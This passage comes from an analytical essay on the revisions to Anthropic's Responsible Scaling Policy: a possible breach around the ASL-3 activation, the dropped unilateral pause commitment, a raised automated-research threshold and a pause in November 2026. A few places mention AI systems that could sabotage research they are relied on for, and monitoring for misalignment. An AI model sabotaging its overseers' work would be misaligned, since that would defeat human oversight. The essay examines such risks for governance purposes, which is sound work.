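2. It made that finding for Claude Opus 4, presumably more than eight days before the release.
3. Until 14 May, it therefore had to meet the standard with the old footnote.
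4. If its safeguards had met that standard, it would have had little reason to change the footnote.
5. Its safeguards may therefore have met only the new standard, which would put it in breach from the finding until 14 May.

The fourth step is the weakest, because a company can obey a rule and still want to relax it. Greenblatt suggested that Anthropic might have met the old standard through temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up, perhaps including deleting copies of the weights outside secure storage. Or a late security assessment might have found gaps, which the company covered with temporary measures until it changed the policy. He also said the finding might have come after 14 May, at most eight days before the release, but he hoped it had not. He thought delaying tests until the rule had changed would have been "especially bad".

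The policy makes these explanations hard to check from outside. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve temporary measures, such as moving the model weights to an isolated network, they only have to share the plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic could therefore have followed the policy without telling the public about any such measures.

Anthropic's description of the activation as precautionary doesn't settle the matter. *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the announcement of 22 May, says that the company had not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 required ASL-3. Under the policy, however, Anthropic must treat a model that it cannot clear as if it had crossed the threshold. The matter therefore depends on when the company decided that it could not clear the model, and neither the announcement nor the activation report gives that date. The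 report says that outside auditors suggested important improvements to Anthropic's first design for the ASL-3 controls, but not when they did so or whether their findings concerned insiders.

The February 2026 Risk Report provides some support for the suspicion. In May 2025 Anthropic had said that the risks did not warrant protection against sophisticated insiders. Nine months later, it wrote that defending against them and against the most capable state attackers would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". If Anthropic could not stop sophisticated insiders in 2026, it probably could not in May 2025. This does not prove a breach, because the old footnote promised only to mitigate "most insider risk", and Anthropic could have argued that its controls did so.

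The evidence makes a breach plausible but does not establish one, as Greenblatt himself said. In replies to readers, he added that he did not expect clear and deliberate procedural violations from Anthropic. He thought the company was more likely to edit the policy in ways it could defend.

He also did not think the immediate danger was great. He guessed that current models would cause about 50,000 expected deaths a year if companies released them with no safeguards, and said that temporarily weaker security for Claude Opus 4 "doesn't seem like that big of a deal". His main concern was that outsiders had to trust Anthropic to rule out a breach. He wanted outside audits and public risk assessments before anyone relied on such policies for more dangerous models.

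### How quiet the change was

Anthropic disclosed the amendment on its updates page, in a redline linked from that page, and in the change log at the end of v2.2. The updates page summarised the old and new exclusions in two sentences, and the change log gave the reasons for the change at each threshold. An attentive reader could have learned exactly what Anthropic had changed and why.

Greenblatt acknowledged this. He pointed readers to the redline, although at least one could not find it, and thanked Anthropic for keeping the page and explaining its changes. He also thought most other AI companies had worse safety policies. In his view, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Claude Opus 4 to have crossed CBRN-3, and had much weaker safeguards.

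Anthropic therefore did not hide the change, but it drew so little attention to it that "quietly" is a fair description. On the updates page, the company called v2.2 "a minor revision" without giving the staff numbers needed to justify that label. In the policy's executive summary, it still promised strong protection against "non-state attackers" without mentioning the insiders this excluded.

Anthropic could have explained the change to a wider audience when it launched Claude Opus 4, but it did not mention the amendment in the main text of the announcement. There it described the ASL-3 Standard as suitable against "sophisticated non-state attackers" and promised to keep improving its defences against "more sophisticated insider threats". In the activation report, Anthropic listed sophisticated insiders as out of scope and referred readers to v2.2 for the definition, but did not say there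 that the exclusion was eight days old.

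## The 2026 rewrite and the end of the unilateral pause commitment

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended Anthropic's promise to pause regardless of what its rivals do. Nine months earlier, the summary of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic announced the change openly, in a long post that set out which of its original hopes for the policy had failed.

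### What Anthropic removed and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans, which Anthropic expects to carry out whatever other developers do, from recommendations that it thinks would keep risks low if the whole industry followed them. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| What AI systems can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
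|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them | Show that individuals and small teams gain no significant help, even by stealing the model |
| Help expert teams make new ones | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses and advise policymakers | Show the same for well-resourced attackers |
| Sabotage work that people rely on them for | Report on abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Show that the systems will not make a later catastrophe much more likely |
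| Automate or dramatically accelerate research | Fund ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development and test models for bad intentions | Show that even leading states and malicious insiders gain no significant help |

Anthropic therefore kept a unilateral minimum for known weapons and expects to meet its own recommendation for them. The gap is widest for automated research. v2.2 called for at least ASL-4 security for a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress. Under v3.0, Anthropic promises to research better security but does not commit to a particular level. The recommendation covers every insider up to the chief executive, including those with access whom Anthropic excluded from its own standard in May 2025. The new list of thresholds also omits radiological and nuclear weapons, which CBRN-3 had covered.

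Anthropic replaced the old commitments with a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports. It says it will "strive to avoid" making a Roadmap goal less ambitious just because it cannot meet that goal. Anthropic reports a good early record. It gave itself until January 2027 to match or beat the outsiders it pays to find ways around its weapons filters. It reported success in October 2026, though it had chosen the goal, run the comparison and graded the result itself.

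In the Risk Reports, Anthropic must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. It must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its contribution looks small next to that of rivals' models. If that comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision to proceed, the board and the LTBT must both approve the report. The trust can therefore veto the use of the argument that ended the pause commitment, but not the text of the policy.

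Version 3.0 made outside review compulsory only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that an outside researcher could not judge its conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if it can automate or dramatically accelerate research. When Anthropic published v3.0, it said none of its models required such a review yet.

### When Anthropic must still delay

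Appendix A of v3.0 contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, Anthropic must delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.
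- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but does not have to delay anything.

Suppose Anthropic is about to build a highly capable model and three rivals are close behind. If all three can show that they have contained the risk, Anthropic must wait until it matches them. If only two can, it has no duty to wait. It also has no duty to wait if it cannot tell, because either duty to delay applies only when Anthropic has clear or strong evidence. One careless competitor would therefore free Anthropic, and every other company that adopted the same terms, from having to wait.

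Appendix A never requires Anthropic to delay a model whose only dangerous ability is helping people make weapons, because "highly capable" there refers to research ability. Anthropic would still have to maintain its ASL-3 protections for such a model.

### The argument over a lone pause

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, the evidence about dangerous abilities was ambiguous. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, which was inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Second, the US government had shifted its attention to competitiveness and growth. Third, a company acting alone might be unable to build the safeguards that the most capable models would need. RAND calls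 its highest security standard, which is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable attackers, "currently not possible".

Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they would be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. It argued instead that a unilateral pause could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

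This is a serious argument, but it assumes that rivals would continue at nearly the same speed during the pause and that Anthropic's safety work at the frontier is worth more than the risk its own models add. Anthropic did not try to estimate either in the announcement. A short pause to fix a known problem also has much smaller drawbacks than an indefinite one. Anthropic conceded in v3.0 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", which means it gave up the commitment in anticipation.

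Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who wrote the personal post on v3.0, also argued that the policy had always allowed for such a change. That is much more true of v2.0 than of v1.0. Anthropic's introduction to v3.0 is hard to reconcile with his account, because it describes the previous policy as a promise to reduce risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This description ignores the v2.0 footnote on reckless rivals, but anyone who read only the summary of v2.2 would have understood the promise that way.

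GovAI thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It valued the Roadmap and the Risk Reports for their transparency, but noted that both still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It also worried that other companies would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding enough to compensate.

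In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz puts more weight on keeping promises. He would like companies to honour their thresholds even when they think a case should not count. He still takes such policies seriously, but no longer literally. He expects a developer to change a threshold or find another way to ignore it if a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed a threshold even if it hasn't.

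GovAI's argument gives Anthropic a good reason to be honest about a promise it did not intend to keep, but it does not show that the company was unable to keep it. Mowshowitz's preference also has a drawback, because a company that honours a badly drawn threshold may stop useful work for no benefit. But outsiders cannot rely much on a threshold that the company can redraw whenever it seems wrong.

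### The four amendments after v3.0

The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers all four amendments since v3.0, and the main changes were these:

| Version | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| v3.1 | The research threshold refers to the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity | Clarifying, but settles on the higher bar |
| v3.1 | Anthropic may pause in situations that Appendix A does not cover | Clarifying |
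| v3.2 | The LTBT can request outside reviews, must approve the reviewers and gets regular briefings | Tighter |
| v3.3 | For new weapons, a model must be able to replace scarce specialists, but the harm need only match COVID-19 | Looser on ability, tighter on harm |
| v3.4 | The research threshold also requires progress to be twice as fast as the best earlier pace | Looser |
| v3.4 | At least 200 employees see the fully unredacted Risk Report, instead of all regular-clearance staff | Looser |
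| v3.4 | A Risk Report may describe the situation up to 30 days before publication | Looser |
| v3.4 | Anthropic must disclose that it has made each redaction | Tighter |
| v3.4 | Several outside reviewers may divide a report between them | Clarifying |

The trust's new powers are the most useful addition. Anthropic must now arrange an outside review whenever the trust asks for one, even if no model is highly capable, though the review may be private.

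The narrower circulation of unredacted reports weakens a check Anthropic cited in v3.0, which was that many employees would see the full report and could object if the public version left out too much. Anthropic now says, reasonably, that some information is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company, and other regular-clearance staff still get a version with minimal redactions. But those staff can no longer compare the public version with the full report.

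Anthropic also made a small loosening, easy to miss, in its commitment to internal review of Risk Reports. In v3.0 it promised that "separate internal reviewers" would give comprehensive feedback on each report, but in v3.4 it promises only to solicit comprehensive internal feedback. The change log's one entry on the subject, for v3.1, mentions a change in "how we use internal feedback".

### A higher bar for automated research

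The most important amendment changed the test for when AI begins to speed up AI research dramatically. Version 3.0 kept Anthropic's earlier test, which was two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, within one year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced this with two alternative tests. The first is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause of much of the doubling.

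v3.4 also requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest pace Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. Further acceleration must now seem likely, whereas v3.1 required only that it be possible.

Suppose Anthropic's best earlier pace was a ninefold improvement a year. New ideas then become harder to find. Without AI tools the pace would fall to threefold, but the tools keep it at ninefold. One year then achieves what two years would have achieved without AI (3 × 3 = 9), which satisfies the speed test in v3.1. Under v3.4, Anthropic would need an 81-fold improvement in a year (9 × 9).

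Anthropic argues that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace may stay steady. That is a fair reading of the threshold's purpose. But in this example AI systems would be doing much of the company's research, so they could already sabotage it. Someone who stole the model could also gain the same boost. Both dangers exist whether or not Anthropic's overall pace is rising.

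Anthropic also uses this threshold to define "highly capable", so raising it means that compulsory outside review and both of the Appendix A commitments that can require a delay start later. The change log explains the new threshold but does not mention these consequences.

### Crossing the threshold

Anthropic made the change a week before 15 July, the date as of which the August Risk Report assesses its models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR used figures in the private version of the Risk Report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97, just short of the required doubling. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic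 leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold.

It isn't clear that the July models would have crossed the old threshold either, although the timing could suggest that Anthropic changed it as the company got close. Anthropic also soon declared that it had met the new threshold. It wrote on 2 November, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November that it had done so, judging by the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress.

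Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, had reached a similar conclusion four days earlier. She works at METR but took no part in its investigation. She relied on METR's findings that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had lasted.

Outsiders cannot fully check either conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

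The declaration was public but easy to miss. On 12 November, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The newest entry on the policy page was still the August Risk Report, and the latest policy version there was still v3.4. The news spread the following week. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news item, cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy just before its stock market listing.

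It is uncertain whether the declaration makes outside review compulsory. Anthropic calls a model highly capable if the model itself crosses the threshold, but since v3.1 the company can cross it through its overall pace, without any single model doing so. The day before the declaration, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have met the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, headed his section on this part of the assessment "We Are Being Gaslit Here". The declaration and the statement about Mythos 5.2 can both be true, but together they would allow Anthropic to say that it has passed the threshold and has no highly capable model to review.

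So far Anthropic has invited reviews voluntarily. METR (2026) reviewed part of the first Risk Report in May, and later updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. But Anthropic can set stricter terms for a voluntary review than for a compulsory one. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that the company could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, although it did neither. In a compulsory review, the reviewers may publish anything that is not confidential.

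The declaration would probably have had much larger consequences under v2.2. The definitions differ, but a company that expects to double its best earlier pace would probably have met the old threshold for dramatic acceleration too. Anthropic would then have needed to prevent theft by states, although it had admitted in February 2026 that it could not yet stop the most capable ones. Unless its security had improved enough since then, it would have had to stop training more capable models or openly invoke the exception for reckless rivals, neither of which v3.4 required.

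### The pause of November 2026

Anthropic did choose to slow down that month. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the aim was for safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

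Amodei presented these steps as voluntary, and the policy does not seem to have required them. Anthropic's declaration may have met the part of Appendix A that concerns a highly capable model. But for the requirement to apply, the company would also have needed clear evidence that no rival would soon have such a model, or strong evidence that all such rivals had contained the risk. The prospectus suggests that Anthropic's lead was not secure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company claimed there that it would lose to its rivals if it did not get AI to improve itself. The pause is consistent with a sentence Anthropic added to Appendix A in v3.1, which leaves it free to pause when the appendix does not require it.

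Mowshowitz had also concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. The delay shows it was willing to slow down alone, at least for six weeks. It also weakens the case for dropping the old commitment, because Anthropic evidently thought a short unilateral pause could do more good than harm. But the policy has no rule for when the company has improved its security, alignment or filters enough to resume, so outsiders have no agreed standard for judging whether it restarts too soon.
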